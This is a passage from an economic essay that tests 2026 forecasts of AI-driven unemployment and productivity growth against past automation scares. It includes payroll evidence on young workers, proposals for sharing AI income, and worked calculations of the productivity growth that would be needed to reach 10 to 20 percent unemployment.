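Both of Acemoglu's middle numbers now look low. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and the 27 percent from experiments with early chatbots. Later estimates are mostly higher. Aghion and Bunel found 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is still close to Acemoglu's, with output only 1.5 percent higher by 2035. His figure of 0.07 points is almost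 impossible to confirm because productivity statistics ordinarily vary by more than that, though a gain of a full point a year would refute it. He too has a position to defend. In *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book with Simon Johnson, he argued that new technology spreads its gains only when society makes it do so.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues fall between the two sides. On average, they gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical government and private forecasts. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, they expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62 to 55 percent. They attributed about half of that drop, some 10 million jobs, to AI. Open Philanthropy, which also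 funds research on AI risk, paid for the survey.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, attached no probabilities to their three scenarios. A user of their model chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model calculates the resulting changes in output, pay and jobs.

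Tasks in the model complement one another. If the price of the work AI does halves relative to other work, buyers take only about 41 percent more of it, so the share of spending that goes to AI's tasks falls. The tasks that still need people then limit growth. Displaced office workers look for jobs in other occupations, but some stay unemployed for a while because, for example, a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician.

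In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Output is 1.6 percent higher than without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of tasks and output is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows 15 percent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. This is the only scenario in which unemployment, at 11.9 percent, is within Amodei's range.

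The model leaves out advances in robots, which could make the extreme scenario more disruptive. It also leaves out the effect that the Triple Revolution committee feared, that displaced workers would spend less and so put others out of work. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the calm statistics of 2026 are compatible with all three.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

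The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they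 had, which is how Hunt and Hunt had expected firms to respond to robots.

Total employment in the sample grew 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4 percent, so there was no broad displacement.

Several findings suggest that AI is a cause of the gap. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it persists when technology firms are excluded, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks. Other findings weaken the case. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged around the pandemic, the gap shrinks once the researchers control for education, and national surveys show a smaller one. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. The three researchers call their results descriptive, not causal. Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that advises firms on adopting AI, so he gains from interest in the subject, though not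 obviously from this result.

Evidence from abroad is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but firms that adopted AI did not account for it. A weak job market for all new entrants could explain the Canadian result and part of the others.

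Even if AI caused the entire 19 percent gap in the United States, the gap is well short of the half that Amodei forecast, with three and a half years left in the forecast period.

### Code and finished software

AI has spread fastest in software, and Anthropic's own figures are the most dramatic. According to Infobae's account of the company's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for that estimate, and a company seeking investors wants such figures to look large.

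Writing 45 times as much code does not mean producing 45 times as many useful products, because code is only one part of making software. In a study of many developers that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not keep pace even with releases. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users, and AI had sped up those steps much less.

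### The national figures

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. It had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the same year and prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less.

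One economist whom Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. That may be right, but by the 1966 commission's arithmetic, a labour force that shrinks 0.6 percent a year lets employment fall just as fast without any rise in unemployment. The unemployment rate is therefore a weaker test of AI's effect than it seemed when Amodei made his forecast. The share of adults with a job, 59.3 percent in November according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), reflects job losses even when people stop looking for work, but it also falls as the population ages.

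For now, the AI boom is also creating some jobs. Manufacturing added 13,000 in November, helped by heavy investment in AI, and construction added 8,000.

Output per hour is still growing only a little faster than its long-run average. Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that this measure of US productivity would grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so Gordon will win only if growth falls below about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade. A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth, because some of it came before ChatGPT.

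### Proposals for sharing AI income

Amodei's first proposal, in 2025, was a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn from their models. Axios suggested that it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion a year at that rate would require $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly the annual output of the United States. Split equally, $1 trillion would give each American adult about $3,700.

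His June 2026 essay went further. It proposed wage insurance, which makes up the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income.

The accompanying plan, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties the response to the unemployment rate:

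1. At about 5 percent, the government would fund training and wage insurance and expand accounts that give people a stake in the stock market.
2. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance, help particular industries and consider slowing the pace of layoffs.
3. At unprecedented levels, it would replace income for much of the workforce, through a basic income, a public investment fund or shares in companies.

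Linking payments to a measured outcome avoids the problem of the Triple Revolution committee, which asked for a permanent income based on a forecast. But the unemployment rate can mislead when people leave the labour force, and Anthropic says governments should also watch participation, wages and labour's share of income. The company has an interest in the first step, because the accounts can now hold only index funds and letting them buy stakes in AI companies would bring those companies new investors. Anthropic also committed $200 million of its own money to research on policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme.

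In his most detailed plan, from 2021, Altman proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and paying the proceeds to every adult. He thought the payments could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade, at a total cost of some $3.4 trillion a year, if those assets roughly doubled in value. In June 2026 President Trump said that AI companies would discuss "giving back something to the public", but he did not say what (Fortune, 2026).

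In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8 percent of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income, and 13.7 percent supported a job guarantee, whereas the general public supported all three.

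## What the cases share, and whether AI claims share it

Past cases are a guide to the AI forecasts of 2026 only if those forecasts share the features that made the earlier ones fail. Seven features recur in the errors. The table compares the six main cases with the 1966 automation commission, whose forecast did fairly well. The commission is included because a feature that a good forecast also had cannot by itself explain why the others failed. A dash means the feature has no bearing on the case. The OGAS column includes the Soviet party's 1961 programme.

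| Feature | Technocracy | Triple Revolution | OGAS | Cybersyn | Robots for 1990 | General Motors | 1966 commission | AI claims in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plant taken as typical | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Some |
| Short upturn extrapolated | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Some |
| Slump read as permanent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | None |
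| Demand assumed not to respond | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly | – | No | None |
| Complementary investment left out | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Some |
| Programme or product attached | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Political capacity taken for granted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes | Some |

Technocracy and the Triple Revolution memorandum have nearly every feature on the list, and no other case has more than two in full. These two were also the only cases to forecast every step from new machines to a new way of paying people. The match is partly circular, because these two failures suggested most of the features. A new forecast with several of them deserves closer checking, but the resemblance does not prove it wrong.

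### How the AI claims compare

The technocrats mistook the best case for the typical one when they generalized from the best blast furnaces, as did the Triple Revolution committee when it used the cheapest machine that could replace a worker. Roger Smith of General Motors made a subtler version of this mistake when he visited Toyota and concluded that GM needed robots. Experience at the two companies' joint plant later suggested that management mattered more. But the robot forecasters worked from industry-wide totals, and the Soviet and Chilean planners did not build their case on a model factory. The 1966 commission surveyed the country's 36 largest industries and found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020).

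Among AI claims, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* comes closest to the error these cases share, since it applies a gain of 175.1 percent per task to a fifth of all the work in the economy. Readers could make the same error with Anthropic's figures on its own engineers' coding. Those engineers work for the company that built the tool, in the trade the tool suits best. Like the best blast furnace, they are an exceptional case, and most offices will not get the same result.

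The 1964 committee extrapolated from three good years of productivity growth, and the robot forecasters did the same with ten years of growth from a base of 200 machines. The Soviet party assumed that the fast growth of the 1950s would last two more decades. GM's target of 14,000 robots, by contrast, was a plan. *AI 2027* extrapolates from a few years of rapid improvement in AI to systems that surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. Extrapolation has worked well for AI test scores, which in 2026 exceeded both the prediction market's forecast and a straight-line projection. Extending the AI trend to output per hour is much riskier, because output per hour has grown only slightly faster than usual.

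Technocracy grew out of the Depression, the memorandum out of years of sluggish growth, and Pat Choate's warning about factory jobs out of the recession of the early 1980s. The AI forecasts did not come out of a weak economy. Amodei first warned of mass unemployment when the US rate was a little over 4 percent. If a recession came in 2027 and unemployment rose to 7 percent, many people would say that his forecast was coming true, whatever had caused the rise.

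The technocrats thought that people could consume only so much, and the committee thought that spending could not keep up with output. The first idea was badly wrong. Autor (2015) estimates in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that an average American worker in 2015 could have had the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people preferred to work more and buy more. The main AI forecasts do not repeat that error. When Amodei warned of 20 percent unemployment in an interview, he also imagined the economy growing 10 percent a year. For employment to fall at the same time, output per hour would have to grow even faster, at more than four times its recent rate. He expects demand to grow and machines to do the extra work. The technocrats' critics did not have to answer that argument, because the machines of 1933 could not have done the extra work.

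The AI claims are weaker on complementary investment. The technocrats ignored the labour that built and supplied the modern mills, the committee compared a machine's price with one worker's wage, and GM bought robots faster than it trained people to run them. Cybersyn's team did better by designing the system around one shared computer and telex machines that the state already owned. The 1966 commission allowed up to 19 years between an invention and its main effect on the economy. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* has no term for adoption, and Amodei's original range of one to five years gives firms less time to reorganise than GM spent on its failed attempt. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues avoid the problem by letting users choose how widely firms adopt AI.

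Nearly every forecast was tied to a programme or a product, including that of the 1966 commission, whose members represented unions and a computer company. Such ties therefore don't separate good forecasts from bad, but they are a reason to check the numbers. In *Automation Anxiety*, Susskind (2025) advises discounting AI companies' forecasts, partly because the companies have a financial interest in talking up their systems. People with an interest can also offer reassurance. Bix (2000), in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, describes how company leaders, scientists and engineers in the 1930s answered the fear of machines with a public relations campaign of advertisements, speeches and World's Fair exhibits.

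The commission's worst mistake was about political capacity. Daniel Bell, one of its members, wrote that "full employment is no problem, without war, in any modern economy" whose government would use its fiscal powers, but the inflation of the 1970s made those powers much harder to use. Howard Scott did not explain how engineers would take power, and Viktor Glushkov's network needed the cooperation of ministries that stood to lose from it. Among AI claims, Elon Musk's "universal high income" is the clearest example of this problem, because he has not said who would pay it. Anthropic's plan is more careful, with steps that depend on the unemployment rate, but it relies on Congress to pass large programmes in time. Congress considered President Nixon's much smaller income guarantee for years and never enacted it.

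### Why the worry keeps coming back

Several scholars see the AI debate as the latest round of an old one. Bix traces it in the United States from 1929 to 1981, with government, unions and business each taking a side. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace it back to the eighteenth century in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. They cite David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, who changed his mind in 1821 and decided that machinery could harm workers as a class. They also note that in 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labour force would be needed to produce all the goods people wanted. Those thirty years ended in 2025, and about half of the world's workers still work in farming, mining, manufacturing and construction. Some are poor farmers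 whose work a tractor could do, but far too few to bring the share needed close to 2 percent.

Mokyr and colleagues observe that the worry often appears when growth slows, as in the 1930s and the 1970s. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav goes further, arguing that visions of the automatic factory returned in the 1830s, 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s because the economy was not creating enough jobs. In his account, people then blame technology for a problem caused by slow growth.

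This explanation fits 1933 and 1964 well but other periods less well. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* describes a *New York Times* article from the 1920s that blamed machines for putting men out of work, at a time when unemployment was 4.2 percent. The present wave also began when unemployment was low. Benanav could reply that the unemployment rate does not capture the problem. He has argued all along that weak demand for labour shows up as bad jobs more than as joblessness, and labour's share of US output reached a record low in 2026. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it makes the theory hard to test, because in most decades somebody can point to falling pay, insecure work or a falling labour share.

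The American Interest describes a looser pattern that fits more of the record. In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasters worried about too much leisure in good times and mass unemployment in bad times, and either way they overestimated how fast automation would arrive.

Explaining why people worry also does not show whether they are right this time. Benanav acknowledges this, writing that the breakthroughs could arrive at any time. To judge the forecast, we need to know why jobs survived earlier machines.

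Autor argues that machines usually take over some steps of a job and make the remaining steps more valuable. He uses a model by economist Michael Kremer in which one faulty part can ruin the whole product. Suppose a product takes ten steps, a mistake in any of them spoils it, and each step goes right 90 percent of the time. The product then comes out right 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A worker who improves one step to 99 percent raises that figure by about 3.5 percentage points. If machines have already brought the other nine steps to 99 percent, the same improvement adds 8.2 points, so automating those steps has more than doubled the value of good human work on the last one.

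Not every worker gains from this. Autor notes that a labourer who is skilled with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses out, and that newcomers entering the valuable work can hold down its pay. The model also assumes that people still do at least one step of the work, so it explains why jobs survived two centuries of partial automation but doesn't show that they would survive complete automation. Autor accepts that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

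### The argument that AI breaks the pattern

Anton Korinek, an economist who has advised the G7 governments and is now on leave at Anthropic, bases his argument on that missing guarantee. In a lecture published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he divides economic history by which resource was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and most people earned barely enough to live on. Machines then made land less important and workers scarce, so wages rose for two centuries. If AI and robots can do what workers do, owners can add labour by building another server farm. Workers would no longer be scarce, and competition would push their pay down to the cost of the machines that could replace them.

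In a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, as in Autor's account. Wages then collapse at about 80 percent automation. That threshold depends on the simulation's inputs, and nobody knows where it would be in a real economy. Still, the result means that rising wages today are compatible with a collapse later.

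Korinek also tries to explain why other economists are slower to worry. In UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), he suggests that decades of correcting the lump of labour fallacy may make it harder for them to notice when the rules change. Like Benanav's theory, this explains why people might hold a view but doesn't show that the view is wrong.

Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. In his account, machines replace workers at some tasks and raise demand for them at others, and earlier generations worried too much because they underestimated the second effect. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, argues that progress could now weaken that effect as machines take over the tasks to which displaced people would have moved. He thinks the demand for human work would wither gradually rather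 than collapse, and he calls this possible but not inevitable.

The two groups disagree more about how much work will remain that only people can do than about history. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* suggests that both could be right in turn, with AI behaving like earlier automation at first and differently later. If so, two centuries of job growth cannot settle the question, because people still did most of the tasks throughout. The record is a much better guide to the next few years than to an economy where AI does nine tasks in ten. Mokyr and colleagues are right to call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything, but having a comparative advantage in some work does not guarantee people a living wage.

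Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a discussion that February in which Natasha Sarin, a Yale professor, said the data showed no difference in employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Korinek replied that the investment data were less ambiguous, since the leading laboratories were making hundred-billion-dollar bets. His evidence is weak because large investments show only what executives expect. The robot forecasters who relied on GM's plans in the 1980s made the same mistake. Sarin's evidence also has a weakness, because the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did find a gap among the youngest workers.

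Economists remain divided. In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 of them about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five a loss and three a gain. A month later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could bring a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatures are weaker evidence for a forecast than they look, because people can agree that governments should prepare without agreeing on what is coming. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, said he signed because AI needs redirecting so that it works for workers.

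### What is new about AI

The most obvious difference between AI and earlier machines is that software spreads without new factories. In the 1980s, each robot buyer had to pay for engineering work specific to its own factory, which often cost more than the robot. An AI company can serve a new customer from data centres it has already built. It needs a great many of them, but each can serve customers in any country. So AI can pass the adoption link faster than robots did, and it has. But the productivity link still requires each firm to change how it works. Even in software, where AI has spread furthest, the number of releases has grown much less than the amount of code.

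AI also affects cognitive work, which earlier machines mostly did not. Mokyr and colleagues, who doubt that work is ending, point out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, compare or read. If computers learn to do these things, they write, "it seems frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, because most jobs have a physical part. If AI did all of that work at no cost and the economy still needed everything else in the same proportions, the people and equipment it freed could expand the rest. Output would then rise by between 11 percent (1/0.9) and 25 percent (1/0.8). Spread over ten years, that is 1 to 2 points of extra growth a year.

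That would be a very large one-time gain, many times Acemoglu's estimate, but not explosive growth. The calculation omits the cognitive parts of physical jobs, so it is too low if AI helps nurses and builders as well as accountants, though it is too high if firms need longer than ten years. We can also learn little from it about who would suffer. If one worker in seven did purely cognitive work and lost their job within a decade, many would struggle to find comparable work, even if total employment held up.

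AI differs most from the cases of the 1980s in how fast it is improving. The robot forecasts depended on machines that could assemble parts, which came late, whereas AI systems have often reached a level of ability years before forecasters expected. Fast improvement does not guarantee fast adoption, and it may even slow some firms down, since a company that redesigns its work around this year's system may have to do it again next year. But it leaves governments less time to respond. Joel Mokyr, who won a Nobel prize in 2025, said in Marketplace's *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up* (2025) that past changes were slow enough for institutions to adjust and that a very quick one might not be. His worry is consistent with his 2015 paper, which predicted that work would survive but that the transition could be painful and some wages might need topping up from public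 money.

AI also helps with research on AI, and the strongest claims for an AI transition depend on this. UVA Darden's *The AI Takeoff and Future of Work* quotes Sam Altman writing in 2025 that "the takeoff has started". An earlier version of the idea appears in Technocracy, whose writers worried that the factories that made machines had been mechanised too. Unlike those factories, AI systems have begun to invent things.

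How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026. If AI finished that share instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the work would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. These are upper limits, since experiments also need computing power, which takes time to build. The speedup stays small until AI can do nearly all the work and then becomes very large, but the last tenth of the work could prove much harder than the rest. A low figure today is therefore poor evidence for or against a fast change later.

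### Harms that followed the failed forecasts

When a forecast fails, its critics often stop discussing the problem it raised. According to an Econlib review of Bix's book, Americans largely stopped discussing technological unemployment after 1940, partly because economists had become interested in aggregate demand. Coal mining and cotton farming suffered heavy job losses in the years that followed. Nobody can show that the technocrats' failure caused the neglect, since a war and a long boom would have drawn attention away from the subject anyway.

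The link is clearer after 1966. The American Interest argues that the automation debate ended almost as soon as unemployment fell, and that automation began to take a heavy toll on industry a few years later, after the recession of 1973 to 1974. By then the public was worrying about pollution and scarce resources, and politicians blamed Japan for lost factory jobs. Manufacturing output per hour kept growing at close to the 3 percent a year that had alarmed people in the early 1960s. By Benanav's figures, manufacturing's share of American workers fell from 22 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2017. The memorandum's forecast for the whole economy turned out to be roughly right only for manufacturing.

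(Imports and the move of factories abroad account for many of those jobs, perhaps most. That is one reason the damage was easy to blame on something else.)

Office work followed a similar course, declining long after people had predicted it would. Autor shows that the share of Americans in clerical and sales jobs rose from 1940 to 1980 and fell from 1980 to 2010, while low-paid service work expanded. He calls this polarisation, the growth of jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale at the expense of the middle. Total employment kept growing throughout, so the usual test of the old forecasts, whether there were enough jobs, gave reassuring results.

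Economists made the same mistake on a smaller scale with bank tellers, whom they cited for some years as evidence that machines need not eliminate jobs. Autor himself warned in 2015 that the example was not typical, and teller employment was already falling by then.

The oldest and worst example is the handloom weavers, whose trade British factories wiped out within about a generation after 1815. Their descendants could find work in the mills or as telegraph operators, and in the long run wages rose with productivity. Mokyr and colleagues point out that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working life. A claim in 1820 that machines would make workers better off would therefore have been true, but a weaver who heard it would have died before he benefited.

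The pattern could repeat in 2026 if people took low unemployment as a reason to stop looking for effects on jobs. The payroll study found a gap in young people's employment, which AI may or may not have caused. Firms produced most of that gap by hiring fewer people, and layoff counts don't include graduates whom no firm hired. Company announcements wouldn't settle whether AI is the cause either because, as Platformer notes, firms often have reasons to lie about why they cut jobs.

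## Checking an AI forecast with numbers: a worked example

Dario Amodei forecast in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Readers can use official statistics and the 1966 automation commission's identity to work out what would have to happen for this forecast to come true.

### What 10 percent unemployment would take

*The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives the starting figures. In November, 170.5 million people were in the US labour force and 163.6 million of them had jobs, so the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent.

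The calculation also needs three assumptions. Let the labour force grow 0.5 percent a year, which lies between the 0.8 percent of the past decade and the 0.3 percent expected to 2034 in BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025). Let output grow 2.5 percent a year, the surveyed economists' median forecast for 2030. Finally, let the average working week stay the same. For 10 percent unemployment in five years:

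1. The labour force grows to 170.5 × 1.005^5 = 174.8 million.
2. At 10 percent unemployment, 90 percent of those people have jobs, which is 157.3 million.
3. Employment therefore falls by 6.3 million, or 0.8 percent a year.
4. Output grows 2.5 percent a year with 0.8 percent fewer workers, so output per hour has to grow 1.025 / 0.992 − 1 = 3.3 percent a year.

Amodei's deadline is May 2030, three and a half years away, but newspapers keep counting the five years from their own publication dates. The table therefore covers one, three and a half, and five years.

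| Unemployment rate | Reached | Change in employment per year | Productivity growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | In five years | −0.8% | 3.3% |
| 20% | In five years | −3.1% | 5.8% |
| 10% | By May 2030 | −1.3% | 3.9% |
| 20% | By May 2030 | −4.6% | 7.4% |
| 10% | In one year | −5.8% | 8.8% |
| 20% | In one year | −16.3% | 22.4% |

The American economy has come close to productivity growth of 3.3 percent before. Output per hour in the private sector grew 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. The target is a little harder to reach than this comparison suggests, because the calculation also covers government, where measured productivity grows more slowly. Unemployment stayed below 10 percent in those years because output grew fast enough to keep most people employed.

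The lower end of Amodei's range therefore depends at least as much on demand as on machines. If productivity grew 3.3 percent a year, output growth of 3.8 percent would hold unemployment at 4 percent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reports that US growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports a 4.3 percent annual rate for that quarter, so 3.8 percent is high but achievable. For unemployment to reach 10 percent, spending growth would have to fall 1.3 points short of that rate every year for five years without the government or the Federal Reserve making up the difference. That could happen, because displaced workers would spend less and the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut interest rates while prices are rising 3.7 percent a year.

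The upper end, however, would require productivity to grow 5.8 percent a year for five years, more than two and a half times the average rate since 1947. With the 10 percent economic growth that Amodei also imagined, productivity would have to grow 13.5 percent a year, which would nearly double output per worker by 2031.

The productivity growth needed for 10 percent unemployment in five years depends on how fast the labour force grows, and having fewer people looking for work makes the forecast harder to fulfil. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the potential labour force, the one the country would have in normal conditions, grew 0.75 percent in 2025 and would grow only 0.04 percent in 2026. If the labour force didn't grow, the productivity growth needed would rise from 3.3 to 3.8 percent. If the labour force kept shrinking at the past year's rate of 0.6 percent, it would rise to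 4.5 percent. The starting unemployment rate matters less. Starting from 4.5 percent, the rate a year earlier, would lower the productivity growth needed to 3.2 percent.

The productivity growth required depends heavily on output growth. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, projects output growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. If we change only that figure in the calculation, productivity growth of 2.6 percent is enough, and the latest yearly figure is 2.4. But this result is misleading. CBO expects slow output growth partly because it expects the labour force to grow slowly, and it forecasts unemployment of 4.4 percent in 2028. Taking output from one forecast and the labour force from another can produce almost any answer. With 1.8 percent output growth and no labour force growth,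 the requirement is 3.1 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the United States will add 5.9 million jobs by 2035, but this is not evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment. The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year, so its method cannot produce mass unemployment. It also explains that faster productivity growth spread evenly across industries would leave its job projections unchanged.

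If unemployment rose to 10 percent within a year, about 9.4 million fewer people would be working. Automation would have to raise productivity by 8.8 percent to cause that, but an ordinary recession could cause it too. If productivity grew at its usual 2.2 percent, output would only have to shrink by 3.7 percent, roughly what happened in the recession that began in 2007. In 2020, lockdowns raised unemployment from 3.5 to 14.8 percent in two months. A sudden jump to 10 percent in 2027 would therefore almost certainly be caused by a recession, and productivity growth near its usual rate would confirm it.

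### Checking an output claim

Growth of 10 percent a year is a claim that can be checked separately. After five years, output would be 61 percent higher, compared with 13 percent at the 2.5 percent rate, so AI would have to make the economy 42 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Acemoglu's task-based formula can test this, with his labour saving and labour's share of the cost combined into one term:

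share of costs freed = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that firms hand over × cost saving on each.

The first term weights each task by what the economy spends on it, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing. The second is adoption, and the third is the saving in the total cost of the task after paying for the AI and for people to check its work. If AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 30 percent and labour is 60 percent of its total cost, the saving is 18 percent.

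If the product is *x*, and firms use the freed people and equipment to produce more of everything, output rises by 1/(1 − *x*) − 1. Here are some invented inputs, with the growth spread over five years.

| Tasks AI can affect | Handed over | Cost saving | Costs freed | Extra output | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% | 3.1% | 0.6 points |
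| 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% | 6.4% | 1.2 points |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 12% | 13.6% | 2.6 points |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 24% | 31.6% | 5.6 points |

No input changes by more than a factor of four, but the extra output rises from 1.5 to 31.6 percent. Economists can therefore disagree widely without anyone making an arithmetical mistake. Most of their estimates are near the top of the table. CBO assumes AI will add just 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

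An extra 42 percent requires saving about 30 percent of all costs. If AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, firms would have to hand all of them to AI within five years and halve the cost of each. The formula leaves out faster scientific progress, which is the main hope of people who expect explosive growth. In their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues found that AI's help with research raised labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, though they think this estimate is probably too low.

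*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports a gain of 175.1 percent per task. This is a gain in speed, not a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the cost of each unit by 64 percent. If we use 64 percent and keep the other inputs the same, the saving is about 7 percent of costs, and output rises by about 8 percent instead of 20. Output would rise by 20 percent only if buyers shifted heavily towards the work that became cheaper. If they respond as weakly as Korinek and colleagues assume, it rises by about 10 percent.

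The formula also shows that the same AI could raise either output or unemployment, depending on whether displaced workers find new work. Suppose, for simplicity, that all costs are labour and that AI frees 6 percent of them, as in the middle row of the table. If firms find other work for the people they no longer need, output rises by about 6 percent. If nobody rehires them, output stays the same and unemployment rises from 4 to about 10 percent.

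### Multiplying the links

For AI itself to cause 10 percent unemployment by May 2030, the first four links in the chain have to hold: capability, adoption, productivity and employment. Distribution and politics matter for the remedy, not for this claim. If a forecaster gives the four links chances of 80, 50, 40 and 30 percent, the chance that all of them hold is 4.8 percent.

That calculation is right only if one link's success doesn't change the odds of the others, and it clearly does. Suppose the four numbers are averages over two equally likely worlds, one where AI advances quickly and one where it advances slowly (the probabilities are invented).

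| Link | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of entry-level office work | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Firms hand that work over | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Productivity grows at least 3.9% a year | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Demand lags far enough behind | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 25.2% | 0.1% | |

The true chance is halfway between 25.2 and 0.1 percent, about 12.7 percent, or more than twice what the averages gave. If firms hand over office work quickly, the fast world becomes much more likely, and the forecaster should raise the estimates for the later links too. An earlier link can also make a later one less likely. Rapid productivity growth lowers prices, which may raise demand and make the employment link less likely to hold. Anyone who multiplies probabilities should therefore estimate how likely each link is once all the earlier ones have held, which is difficult.

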